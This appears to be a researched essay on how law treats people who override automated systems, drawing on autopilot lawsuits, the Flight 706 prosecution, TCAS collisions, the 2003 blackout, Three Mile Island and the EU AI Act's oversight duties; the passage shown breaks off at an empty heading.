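On the morning of 18 July 1947, a US Army fighter on autopilot was crossing an established airway over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles an hour. It hit a small Aeronca Cub, killing the two people inside. The army pilot testified that he looked in every direction every 15 seconds, never saw the Cub, and learned of the collision only after returning to base. At that speed, the fighter covered about nine-tenths of a mile in 15 seconds.

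The families sued the United States. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed found for them, holding that anyone in charge of a plane under "robot control" has an unavoidable duty to keep a constant lookout. The pilot had failed to intervene, and using the autopilot did not excuse that failure. The government paid just under $20,000 in damages.

Later American cases mostly took the same approach. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced how courts and regulators treated autopilots as the devices took over more of the flying. Responsibility stayed with pilots and airlines rather than moving to the designers, even though newspapers had described the early devices as near-replacements for the crew. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, and courts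 have relied on it whether the pilot used the autopilot, misused it or left it off.

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet. The court blamed the pilot for not engaging the autopilot, which it found would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, a court blamed another pilot for entering cloud without using the autopilot. Both courts penalised pilots for flying by hand when the autopilot would have done better, while the court in *Brouse* penalised a pilot for relying on the autopilot too much. A pilot who knew all three cases would have no clear legal reason to prefer doing nothing.

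Manufacturers have usually escaped liability. Elish and Hwang called the pilot a "liability sponge", an idea that Elish later developed into the moral crumple zone. Manufacturers can lose if physical evidence shows that the autopilot malfunctioned, as in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, but a crash often destroys that evidence. *Cleared for Take-Off*, a survey of autopilot litigation by the law firm BLG, describes a case over a military transport crash that killed 21 people. The families alleged that the autopilot had restricted the pilot's inputs without warning, but the court excluded their expert evidence on the alleged defects. There was also evidence that the aircraft was badly loaded and that a pilot had shifted its weight further by walking to the toilet.

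According to Elish and Hwang, American rules for small aircraft required an autopilot that one pilot could disengage quickly or physically overpower. On some larger aircraft, overpowering an engaged autopilot was possible but dangerous. Official guidance assumed that a pilot who recognised a malfunction would need three seconds to start correcting it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang found no studies supporting those times.

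### Japan Airlines Flight 706

On the evening of 8 June 1997, a Japan Airlines MD-11 with 180 people aboard was descending towards Nagoya from Hong Kong. Captain Koichi Takamoto had set a speed of 350 knots, and the autopilot was holding it by raising and lowering the nose. At about 17,000 feet a tailwind suddenly dropped, and the airspeed began to rise as it would in a gust from ahead.

The best second-by-second account in English is the *Japan Airlines 706 Accident Investigation Report* by ALPA Japan, an association of pilots' unions that campaigned for the captain's acquittal. According to ALPA Japan's reading of the flight recorders, the aircraft passed 350 knots at 19:48:15 and reached 368 nine seconds later, above its maximum operating speed of 365. Takamoto said that he turned a wheel on the autopilot panel to reduce the descent, saw no response, and then opened the speed brakes, panels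 on the wings that create drag.

At 19:48:23 the nose began to rise sharply, and within a few seconds the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft pitched up and down five times in about 15 seconds. The motion pressed people in the cabin into the floor with a force of nearly three times their weight, then threw them upwards. The seatbelt sign had been on for about three minutes, but the cabin attendants were still working. The aircraft landed safely 26 minutes later. One flight attendant, aged 33, suffered severe head injuries and died 20 months after the flight.

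#### What the investigators concluded

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official report, *航空事故調査報告書* (1999), attributed the upset largely to the captain. It concluded that he had pulled back on the control column to slow the aircraft while the autopilot was still engaged. The autopilot disconnected, the nose shot up, and his attempts to steady the aircraft produced the oscillation.

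A pull could do this because of how the MD-11 is designed. Four hinged panels on the tail, called elevators, raise and lower the nose. The autopilot drives one of them, and cables normally make the other three follow. If a pilot pulls hard against the autopilot, three panels move with the column while the autopilot pushes its panel further the other way to hold its course. When the difference between the panels becomes large enough, the autopilot disconnects. The fourth panel then swings into line with the others, and the nose jumps.

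Pilots could avoid the jolt by disconnecting the autopilot with a button before pulling. Material from a manufacturer's seminar, reprinted by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, told crews "NEVER Override the Autopilot". This advice concerned how to take over from the autopilot, since the same material told crews to disengage it if it was not restoring the aircraft to a satisfactory attitude.

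The commission also reprinted a bulletin about a similar American Airlines upset in 1996. The aircraft had begun to level off, but the crew thought the autopilot was failing to do so and kept adjusting its vertical speed. Each adjustment cancelled the manoeuvre, and the apparent failure persuaded them to take over. Someone disconnected the autopilot while pulling on the column, and the nose rose sharply, injuring four people.

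Flight 706 may have involved a similar misunderstanding. The autopilot used a smoothed airspeed measurement that lagged behind the figure on the pilots' display, so it could appear not to respond to an overspeed that its own measurement did not yet show. The commission recommended reducing the difference between the two figures. It also wanted the manufacturer to prevent abrupt pitching after a forced disconnection and to consider a warning that a pilot was overriding the autopilot. Aviation Week's *Japan Wants FAA To Improve MD-11 Autopilot System* reported that the investigators had named the system's limited capability as a major cause.

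#### Whether the captain overrode anything

Takamoto denied pulling the column. ALPA Japan's *日本航空 706 便（MD-11 型機）事故* argued that the recorded forces could not have caused the upset. It relied on a document that the manufacturer sent the commission about three weeks after the accident but the official report left out. According to that document, a force below 20 pounds on the column would not move the elevators away from the autopilot's command. The recorder showed forces of about 7 to 20 pounds for most of the ten seconds before the autopilot disconnected. Simulator tests suggested that a pilot leaning forward to reach the autopilot panel could accidentally put about 10 pounds on the column.

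The force then rose above 25 pounds, the most the recorder could measure. An engineer at the manufacturer inferred that the captain had applied at least 50 pounds, enough to disconnect the autopilot. ALPA Japan replied that the nose had started its sharp rise about three seconds before the disconnection, and that the high force came from the captain's body being thrown about. The commission attributed the apparent sequence to differences in when the recorders logged each measurement.

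The association's own theory was that rapidly changing wind data had overloaded the autopilot's computer just as the speed brakes pushed the nose up. An engaged autopilot would normally have counteracted the brakes. When the association's team opened the brakes in a simulator with the stabilising systems off, the nose rose much as it had on Flight 706. This shows that the theory is possible, but not that the computer failed.

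The recorder measured a force but did not show why the person applied it, as with the accelerator in the Katy crash. ALPA Japan says investigators interviewed the crew three times, for about three hours in all, without asking Takamoto what he had done with the controls during the upset.

#### The charge and the first acquittal

Prosecutors charged Takamoto with professional negligence causing death and injury. According to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, they argued that when the aircraft exceeded its speed limit, he should have pressed the disconnect button and then raised the nose by hand, or slowed down in some other way that did not put excessive force on the column. They accepted that he could take over from the autopilot but alleged that he had done so in the wrong order.

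On 30 July 2004, the Nagoya District Court acquitted the captain. According to ALPA Japan, the judges accepted the official report's version of the facts, including the override, but found that he could not have foreseen the result. This is a narrow defence. Since 1995, Japan Airlines' training guide had explained why pilots must not override the autopilot and warned that a sudden disconnection could put a large load on the aircraft. But the explanation appeared in the guide's discussion of flight in severe turbulence, so a captain trying to slow a descent might not have connected it with injury to people in the cabin.

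The defence would also be harder to use again, because a captain can hardly call the danger unforeseeable once a well-known accident has shown that overpowering this autopilot can kill. The ruling therefore protected Takamoto but gave other pilots no assurance of the same legal protection if they overrode the autopilot.

#### The appeal court's different reasons

The prosecutors appealed, and the Nagoya High Court acquitted Takamoto again in January 2007. According to ALPA Japan's *７０６便裁判 完全無罪判決確定* (2007), the court could not find that he had deliberately overridden the autopilot, because he might have applied force to the column unconsciously before the disconnection. The court also did not accept that this force, which was no more than 20 pounds, had caused the nose to rise. The prosecutors decided on 23 January not to appeal to the Supreme Court, which made the acquittal final.

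The summary comes from the captain's supporters, but the difference between the two rulings is clear enough. The district court excused the captain for an override whose consequences he could not foresee, while the High Court found no proof that he had overridden the autopilot. Neither court held that a pilot may deliberately overpower an engaged autopilot when it seems to be failing. Takamoto waited almost ten years after the flight for a final ruling.

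The case gave pilots a reason to disconnect an autopilot before moving the controls, which takes only a moment and is safer. It gave them much less reason to leave a failing autopilot alone, since exceeding the speed limit was itself dangerous and they would have had to explain it. A frightened pilot might still oversimplify the case and conclude that touching the controls leads to court.

During the trial, Japanese aviation unions said that staff were becoming more concerned with avoiding indictment than with safety, punctuality and comfort (ALPA Japan, *航空３団体・IFALPA 無罪判決への声明*, 2004). This is rare direct testimony that a prosecution affected how operators thought about their work, but the unions issued it while asking for an acquittal, and it describes no flight on which anyone acted differently. In the same document, an international pilots' federation warned that crews would become less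 candid with accident investigators. This separate harm could leave a dangerous design uncorrected.

### When pilot and autopilot push in opposite directions

An earlier struggle between a crew and an autopilot at Nagoya ended in a crash that killed 264 people. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was about two minutes from landing there when it switched into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The co-pilot kept trying to land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer System Precipitated Japan Jet Crash, Probe Finds*.

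According to the official report, posted by the Japan Transport Safety Board, a pilot in this mode could move the elevators while the autopilot moved the larger horizontal stabiliser on the tail the other way. No alarm warned the crew that both were happening. Pushing therefore never gave the co-pilot full control, and the autopilot kept trimming the aircraft to climb.

Two months before Takamoto's first acquittal, a Japanese court ordered China Airlines to pay two claimants about ¥83 million and ¥94 million, and dismissed their claims against Airbus (Courts of Japan, 2004). A larger group of claimants also lost against Airbus. Investigators had treated the design as one cause of the crash, but only the airline had to pay these claimants.

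The two aircraft show how hard it is to design an override. If force on the controls doesn't disconnect the autopilot, the autopilot and the pilot may keep counteracting each other, but if it does, the change can throw people against the ceiling. A manual can include an instruction to press the button first, but a pilot who thinks the aircraft is about to crash will probably reach for the controls.

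### Conflicting orders to climb and descend

Most large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they might collide. If the danger becomes urgent, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When two equipped aircraft are converging, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In the early 2000s, pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they overrode the system by not following the advisory.

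Air traffic controllers also tell pilots to climb or descend, and they usually can't see which advisory a crew has received from the collision warning system. In two cases, seventeen months apart, a controller's instruction contradicted the advisory.

#### The 2001 near miss

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard were converging south of Shizuoka. A trainee controller meant to tell Flight 958 to descend but told Flight 907 instead. The supervisor then intervened but used a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft.

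Flight 907 had begun to descend when its crew received a TCAS advisory to climb. The captain kept descending, as the controller had instructed. Flight 958 received an advisory to descend and followed it, so both aircraft were descending. At the last moment, Flight 907's captain dived beneath the other jet. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

The captain had rejected a machine's correct output because a person with authority had told him to do the opposite. The rules at the time did not clearly state which instruction took priority. Police referred the captain and the two controllers to prosecutors, who charged only the controllers.

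In 2006 the Tokyo District Court acquitted both the trainee and the supervisor. According to The Japan Times, the court found that they could not have foreseen the accident and that confusing the flight numbers had not caused it. In 2008 the Tokyo High Court convicted them of professional negligence, sentencing the trainee to a year in prison and the supervisor to 18 months, both suspended. The convictions became final in October 2010, when the Supreme Court dismissed their appeals in a decision published by the Courts of Japan.

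The Supreme Court did not treat the captain's choice to override the advisory as breaking the chain of causation. He was already descending on a controller's order, and the rules did not clearly require him to follow the advisory instead. This ambiguity helped protect him and left the blame with those whose mistaken instruction had prompted his choice.

#### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying many Russian schoolchildren and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the equipment that would have warned him.

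The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, but the captain kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the advisory, repeated his order. The DHL crew followed their own advisory to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

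German investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev crew had descended against the TCAS advisory. They also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, for tolerating single-person night shifts, and called the international rules on TCAS incomplete and contradictory. If the controller had given no instruction, the two TCAS units would probably have kept the aircraft apart.

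The controller never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed him in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth person convicted. Unlike the Japanese prosecutions, this one concerned the people who had arranged the shift and the maintenance. They had far more time to prevent the accident than the controller did.

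#### Giving the machine priority

After the 2001 near miss, Japan's investigators recommended that international rules state which instruction takes priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, made the priority explicit in its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

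The strongest reason for this rule is that each aircraft's advisory is based on the assumption that the other aircraft will not do the opposite of what its own advisory says. A pilot who descends against an order to climb may fly straight into the path the other crew has been told to take. Independent judgment might catch an error in a medical scan, but here it can defeat a plan that was working. Controllers also have less current information than the warning system about where the aircraft are, and there may be only seconds to discuss a conflict.

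Before the change, a pilot who followed the advisory against a controller's order was disobeying the controller, while a pilot who obeyed the controller could cite the order afterwards. Now a pilot who follows the advisory can cite the rule as a defence, and a pilot who rejects it must show that following it would have been dangerous, for example because the aircraft could not climb without stalling. The rule is therefore meant to discourage overrides, even though it may sometimes make a pilot hesitate to reject a bad advisory.

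Once a pilot reports a collision-avoidance advisory, the controller must stop trying to direct that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Until then, the controller is not responsible for keeping it separated from other affected aircraft. A controller who fears blame for doing nothing might otherwise keep issuing instructions. This protection depends on the controller receiving the report. At Überlingen, the controller gave his first instruction before the advisory, and in the next few seconds he had no way of knowing that he should stay silent.

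Fear of liability is a poor explanation for either captain's decision. Both were obeying an order, had reason to believe that the controller understood the traffic, and would have expected to die in a collision. The rule probably helps mainly by telling crews in advance what to do and letting airlines train them to do it without debate, benefits that would remain even if pilots never thought about liability.

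### Permission to break the rules

Aviation law also gives pilots broad power to use their own judgment. An American regulation makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft and lets that pilot depart from the operating rules in an emergency requiring immediate action, as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must report the departure in writing if the regulator asks. Control-room operators at American nuclear plants have a similar power.

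The regulation lets a captain leave an assigned route and altitude without waiting for permission if, for example, smoke fills the cockpit. This removes one reason to hesitate, the fear of losing a licence for disobeying a rule that no longer makes sense. The regulation applies even if the pilot's decision turns out badly. But an investigator may later ask whether there really was an emergency, whether the pilot deviated more than necessary, and whether the pilot's poor planning caused the trouble.

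American rules let a pilot depart from a controller's clearance to follow a resolution advisory, without having to prove that there was an emergency. A pilot who departs from the clearance on personal judgment has to justify that judgment. This gives pilots some legal reason to follow the advisory even where the law allows either choice. The incentive should be small when the danger is obvious and larger when the pilot only suspects it.

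Emergency authority is also narrower than its wording might suggest. It excuses a breach of the operating rules, but it does not determine whether the pilot flew with reasonable care or who must compensate an injured passenger. Such authority would have been of limited help to Takamoto, because the prosecutors never disputed that he was allowed to disconnect the autopilot and slow the aircraft by hand, but accused him of doing it badly.

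## Control-room operators who could cut power or stop a safety system

Control-room operators usually have longer to decide than pilots and are seldom in physical danger, so fear of blame could influence them more. In August 2003, operators in Ohio might have prevented a huge blackout if they had cut power to some of their own customers. Investigators later proposed legal protection for operators who make such cuts. But a law meant to encourage useful interventions could also encourage harmful ones. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators made the accident much worse by reducing emergency cooling that had started automatically.

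### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

When a transmission line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. An operator can prevent this by *load shedding*, temporarily disconnecting enough customers for the network to safely carry the remaining demand. This is an override because the operator cuts off customers whom a largely automatic network is still supplying.

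Unlike braking a car, cutting some customers' power to prevent a wider blackout (load shedding) hurts people even when it works. Success also removes the evidence that the cut was needed, because the wider blackout never happens and the public sees only that the utility turned off some people's power.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, and some had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced its start to FirstEnergy, the utility responsible for the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed within 37 minutes. A fourth line then overloaded and failed, which set off a cascade too fast for anyone to stop.

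| Time | Minutes before the cascade | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | 112 | The control room's alarm system failed | For over an hour, nobody there grasped that the computers were faulty |
| 15:05 | 61 | The first line failed | They did not know |
| 15:32 | 34 | The second line failed | They saw voltages falling but did not know why |
| 15:41 | 25 | The third line failed | A neighbouring utility told them by phone at 15:45 |
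| About 15:45 | 21 | Smaller lines were failing | A supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | 10 | A neighbouring grid manager warned of an overload on the fourth line | They could not confirm it and thought the trouble lay elsewhere |
| 16:06 | 0 | The fourth line failed | |

Industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after the first failure to make its network safe against another. That deadline passed before the operators knew a line was out. They had received many warnings by phone. At 15:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time and said, "We ain't going to be here much longer."

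The Task Force used a computer model to estimate how much load the operators needed to shed. Cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have reduced the current on that line from 120% of its rating to 101%. It would also have raised the voltage at one end from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%, just above the investigators' minimum of 95%. The area was using 6,715 megawatts that day, so the operators would have had to disconnect more than a fifth of its demand.

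It is less clear how late they could have done this. The investigators concluded that a cut of this size before 16:06 could have averted the blackout, but elsewhere they wrote that by 15:46 it might already have been too late. The amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed, so an earlier cut was much more likely to work.

FirstEnergy might not have managed a late cut anyway, because it had few remotely controlled switches for disconnecting customers and otherwise had to send staff to do it. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set the grid's rules, later ordered the company to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes.

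#### Why a correct cut may look unnecessary

The blackout disconnected about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 41 times the proposed cut of 1,500 megawatts. If harm is proportional to the load disconnected and the cut would certainly prevent the cascade, the cut is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cascade exceeds 1,500 ÷ 61,800, or about 2.4%. The threshold would be lower if the utility could restore power sooner after the cut than after a cascade, and higher if the cut might fail.

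An operator facing a 10% chance of a cascade should therefore cut the load. But operators who did this in ten such emergencies would, on average, prevent one cascade and disconnect customers unnecessarily nine times. The customers in those nine cases could fairly say that they would have kept their power if the operator had done nothing. Even in the tenth case, the utility would need a simulation to prove that they would have lost it anyway, like the one Waymo ran after its test driver swerved in Mountain View.

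### Recommendation 8

The Task Force's eighth recommendation was to "shield operators who initiate load shedding pursuant to approved guidelines from liability or retaliation". The Task Force asked legislatures and regulators to establish that people could not sue operators for cutting power under those guidelines, and to state publicly that such a cut was not a sign of failure. The term "operators" covered both companies and individuals.

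The worry behind this is plausible because customers whom a utility deliberately disconnects know who did it and when, whereas those who lose power in a cascade have to work out which of several companies was at fault, and each can blame the others. After investigators published their interim findings, FirstEnergy's president said that events on any one utility's system could not explain the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. A utility that had deliberately disconnected customers would have found that defence harder to use.

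But nothing in the Task Force's reconstruction suggests that fear of lawsuits stopped anyone from cutting power to customers that afternoon. FirstEnergy had written procedures for doing so, and the investigators concluded that the operators did not use them because, for most of the time, they did not know it might be necessary. Even complete legal immunity would not have repaired the alarms or helped the operators find out which lines had failed.

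Fear of liability could have mattered only during the last 20 minutes or so, when at least some of the staff realised the network was in trouble. Even then, they had other reasons not to act. They disagreed with callers about where the problem was, had no simulator training for emergencies and never formally declared one. American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility, recognised the danger but found no practical way to relieve overloads that crossed company boundaries.

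The Task Force wrote only that operators "may hesitate" without assurances of protection, and gave no example of one who had. Recommendation 8 is best read as a precaution for future operators whose alarms work and who know they should cut the load. Better alarms and training would have helped FirstEnergy's operators more than such protection.

### What protection grid operators received

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported in its *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) that Recommendation 8 needed no further action. Some American state regulators had said informally that existing law gave appropriate protection, and Canadian provinces and territories had reported the same. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had agreed to consider, case by case, utilities' requests to limit their liability in their tariffs, the published terms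 of their service. NERC had adopted standards on when to shed load manually, and the Task Force wrote that operators who followed approved guidelines "are presumed to have adequate protection".

This was much less than the explicit shield it had recommended two years earlier. A regulator's informal opinion does not bind a court. A limit in a tariff may reduce what a utility owes its customers, but it does not stop the utility from dismissing the employee who disconnected them. The Task Force warned that retaliation could strongly discourage operators from acting in time, and said that a NERC standard should address the protection if it was meant to cover all operators.

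Congress did more about the opposite risk, failing to act. At the time of the blackout, NERC could not force utilities to obey its rules. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards mandatory, so a utility that fails to shed load when a standard requires it can face a penalty. Like Parliament's 1913 pilotage reform, this made inaction more expensive without protecting people who intervene and get it wrong.

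An operator's legal protection still depends on who gives the order and where. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages most of that state's grid, ordered utilities to cut off millions of customers to prevent a collapse. Many people sued, and in 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that the council had sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from most claims for damages. The immunity came from the council's public role and did not depend on whether its staff had followed approved guidelines. An ordinary private utility has no such immunity and must rely on its tariff, state law and evidence that it followed the standards.

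### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed.

Within minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. But a gauge suggested that the cooling system was becoming too full, which the operators were trained to prevent, so they shut off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the others. The reactor was actually losing water, and about half of its core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have remained a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

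This override was unnecessary and had serious consequences, but the operators acted in good faith on misleading information, which is why Elish uses them as an example of a moral crumple zone. A law that protected every good-faith intervention would have covered them. That might have been fair, but it would not have helped them choose correctly, and it might have made future operators more willing to switch off equipment that was working.

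The same accident also involved a safety system that operators needed to shut off. The reactor's accumulators were tanks that used pressurised nitrogen to push cooling water into the core. The operators needed to isolate these tanks to keep the nitrogen out of the core, according to a rule proposal by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (1982). The plant's technical specifications, the operating rules attached to its licence, prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation when the NRC licensed the plant. A blanket ban on interfering with safety systems would therefore have been as dangerous as giving operators complete freedom.

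### Permission to depart from a nuclear licence

NRC regulations once allowed no departures from a plant's licence, even in an emergency. The NRC wrote that licence holders were "understandably reluctant" to depart from their licences. It had regular contact with these companies, so its view deserves some weight, but it described no case in which their reluctance had caused harm. Their reluctance also concerned punishment by the regulator rather than lawsuits.

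The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the proposal, as their secretary, Chilk (1982), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded. The final rule followed in 1983. Its current text is section 50.54(x) of Title 10, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, reproduces. It allows a plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if

- the action is reasonable;
- the plant needs to take it immediately to protect public health and safety; and
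- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

Because operators have little time, the last condition does not require them to search every manual before acting. If an engineer finds a permitted alternative a week later, that does not show that the operator broke the rule.

#### Who must approve

At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued for this level of seniority because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. The requirement makes it harder for one person to switch something off on a hunch, but staff can still act quickly because the senior operator is usually in or near the control room.

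The NRC decided not to require its own approval because waiting for it could defeat the purpose of an emergency rule, and its staff at the site might not be qualified to judge the action. The agency also feared that its approval would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. Approval might have reassured an operator, but the NRC wanted the people running the plant to make the decision.

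Managers above the senior operator may make the decision instead, even if they have no operator's licence. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explained that they do not need the senior operator's agreement, although a plant may require it. This preserves the chain of command, but it could let a manager overrule the person who best understands the reactor.

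The NRC has since extended the exception to plants it licenses under its newer rules for advanced reactors. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows a "generally licensed reactor operator" to approve departures at plants whose design relies less on human intervention, and requires a senior operator to approve them at the other plants.

#### What the rule protects against

The NRC said it would review each departure afterwards and might disagree with the company's decision, but would take enforcement action only if the decision had been unreasonable given all the circumstances of the emergency. A reasonable departure that turned out badly should therefore not lead to punishment by the regulator.

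The NRC admitted that its proposal contained little guidance on when a departure was justified and no standards for judging one afterwards, and it asked the public for suggestions. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a rule for unforeseen emergencies, but it leaves an operator less certain of protection than one following a specific instruction.

Like pilots' emergency authority, the exception excuses a breach of operating rules but does not settle who must compensate injured people. For nuclear accidents, the federal Price-Anderson Act handles compensation separately, through insurance that also covers employees. The main remaining risks for an individual operator are probably to their job, licence and reputation.

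### Protecting a procedure or protecting good faith

Recommendation 8 would protect operators only if they follow approved guidelines, while the nuclear rule excuses operators who depart from their guidelines. A general good-faith immunity would be broader than either. The table applies the three approaches to the same four actions and treats the nuclear rule's conditions as a test any industry could adopt.

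| Action | Protection tied to a procedure | Test like the nuclear rule's | Protection for any good-faith act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shedding load when voltage falls below an approved limit | Protected | Not needed, because the guidelines allow it | Protected |
| Shedding load on a hunch, outside the guidelines | Not protected | Protected only if reasonable and immediately necessary | Protected |
| Cutting back the cooling at Three Mile Island | Depends on the procedures in force | Depends on whether the misleading readings made it reasonable | Protected |
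| Isolating the accumulators despite the licence | Not protected | Probably protected | Protected |

Load shedding suits the procedural approach because engineers can study the network in advance and choose a voltage or line loading at which operators should disconnect customers. The operator then has to recognise that the network has reached that limit, but does not have to prove afterwards that a cascade would have followed. This helps because most justified cuts may look unnecessary in hindsight. It also discourages premature cuts, since an operator who acts before the limit is reached loses the protection from liability.

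This approach works only as well as the procedure. If the limit is wrong, the law protects people for acting at the wrong time. Operators at Three Mile Island had been trained to keep the system from filling up, which contributed to their mistake, so legal protection for following instructions might have covered the act that uncovered the core. A procedure also does little good when broken alarms hide the conditions that should trigger it, as they did in Ohio.

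A good-faith rule avoids the need to predict every emergency, but it also protects sincere but careless operators. The nuclear rule also covers unforeseen emergencies, but it requires a reasonable decision and a senior operator's approval. That approval is a weaker safeguard when everyone in the control room is reading the same misleading instruments, because the senior operator may make the same mistake.

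## Reforms that would protect or replace the person who overrides

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to ensure people can override high-risk AI systems, but it gives those people no special protection if an override goes wrong. Reformers have proposed shielding them from liability, making someone else pay, or relying less on people to step in at the last minute.

### What the AI Act requires

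Article 14 of the Act covers *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure, hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or a similar procedure. The design must help them understand the system's limitations and stay alert to automation bias.

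Giving autonomous systems a safe way to stop would make failed overrides rarer, because the operator would not have to take over the task during a crisis. This suits factory machines better than surgical robots in the middle of an operation.

Article 26 concerns the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a power company. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

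The two articles place duties on the developer and the deployer. They don't order the individual overseer to intervene, or protect one whose intervention fails. The Act requires that a radiologist be able to dismiss a system's warning, but if the warning was correct and the patient dies, national law still decides whether dismissing it was negligent. A hospital that gave its radiologists no training, or no real authority to disagree, may have broken Article 26. That would help a claim against the hospital but wouldn't prevent one against the radiologist.

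Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Injured people usually have years to sue, so a deployer that keeps only the minimum may have deleted the record that would have justified an override.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices; and 2 August 2030 for some systems for public authorities. Under the amendment, most high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery, which is left to separate machinery law. The Act already left cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety rules, so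 Article 14 will do little for drivers and pilots.

### Whom an injured European can sue

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Under certain conditions, a court could have presumed that a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system, or to interrupt it when necessary, caused the harmful output. The proposal contained no matching presumption against a deployer whose staff interrupted a system wrongly. It also excluded harm from decisions that people made after taking AI advice into account, because the Commission thought such harm was easy enough to trace. The directive would therefore have added to the pressure to intervene, mainly where machines act by themselves. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement,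 and it did so later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive did become law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still show that a defect caused the harm. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* points to a presumption that makes this easier. If a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how it caused the harm, but the claimant shows that a causal link is likely, the court must presume the link unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

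The directive will probably make failed overrides less risky for the operator. Suppose a defective robot starts cutting in the wrong place, and the surgeon stops it and injures the patient while finishing by hand. If the defect contributed to the injury, the patient can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer, because another person's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the surgeon, but the patient has much less reason to sue the surgeon directly.

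If the robot was working properly and the surgeon stopped it needlessly, there is no defect, so the patient must still sue the surgeon or the hospital under ordinary national law.

### How four reforms would change the operator's choice

In the invented example used earlier, a system has a 30% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a takeover would cut that chance to 10%. The table shows what the operator could expect to pay under different rules.

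| Rule | Operator leaves the system alone | Operator takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Operator bears 5% after inaction and 60% after a takeover | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Safe harbour for every good-faith takeover | $15,000 | $0 |
| Deployer pays for everything | $0 | $0 |
| Maker pays unless the operator was careless | $300,000 | $0 |
| No-fault fund pays | $0 | $0 |

The $300,000 figure is based on the assumption that a court would find it careless to leave the system alone and reasonable to take over. In this example, each reform would remove the operator's financial reason to hesitate. The reforms differ in what happens when the system is working well, whether the victim gets paid, and who has a reason to prevent the next accident.

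### A safe harbour for good-faith overrides

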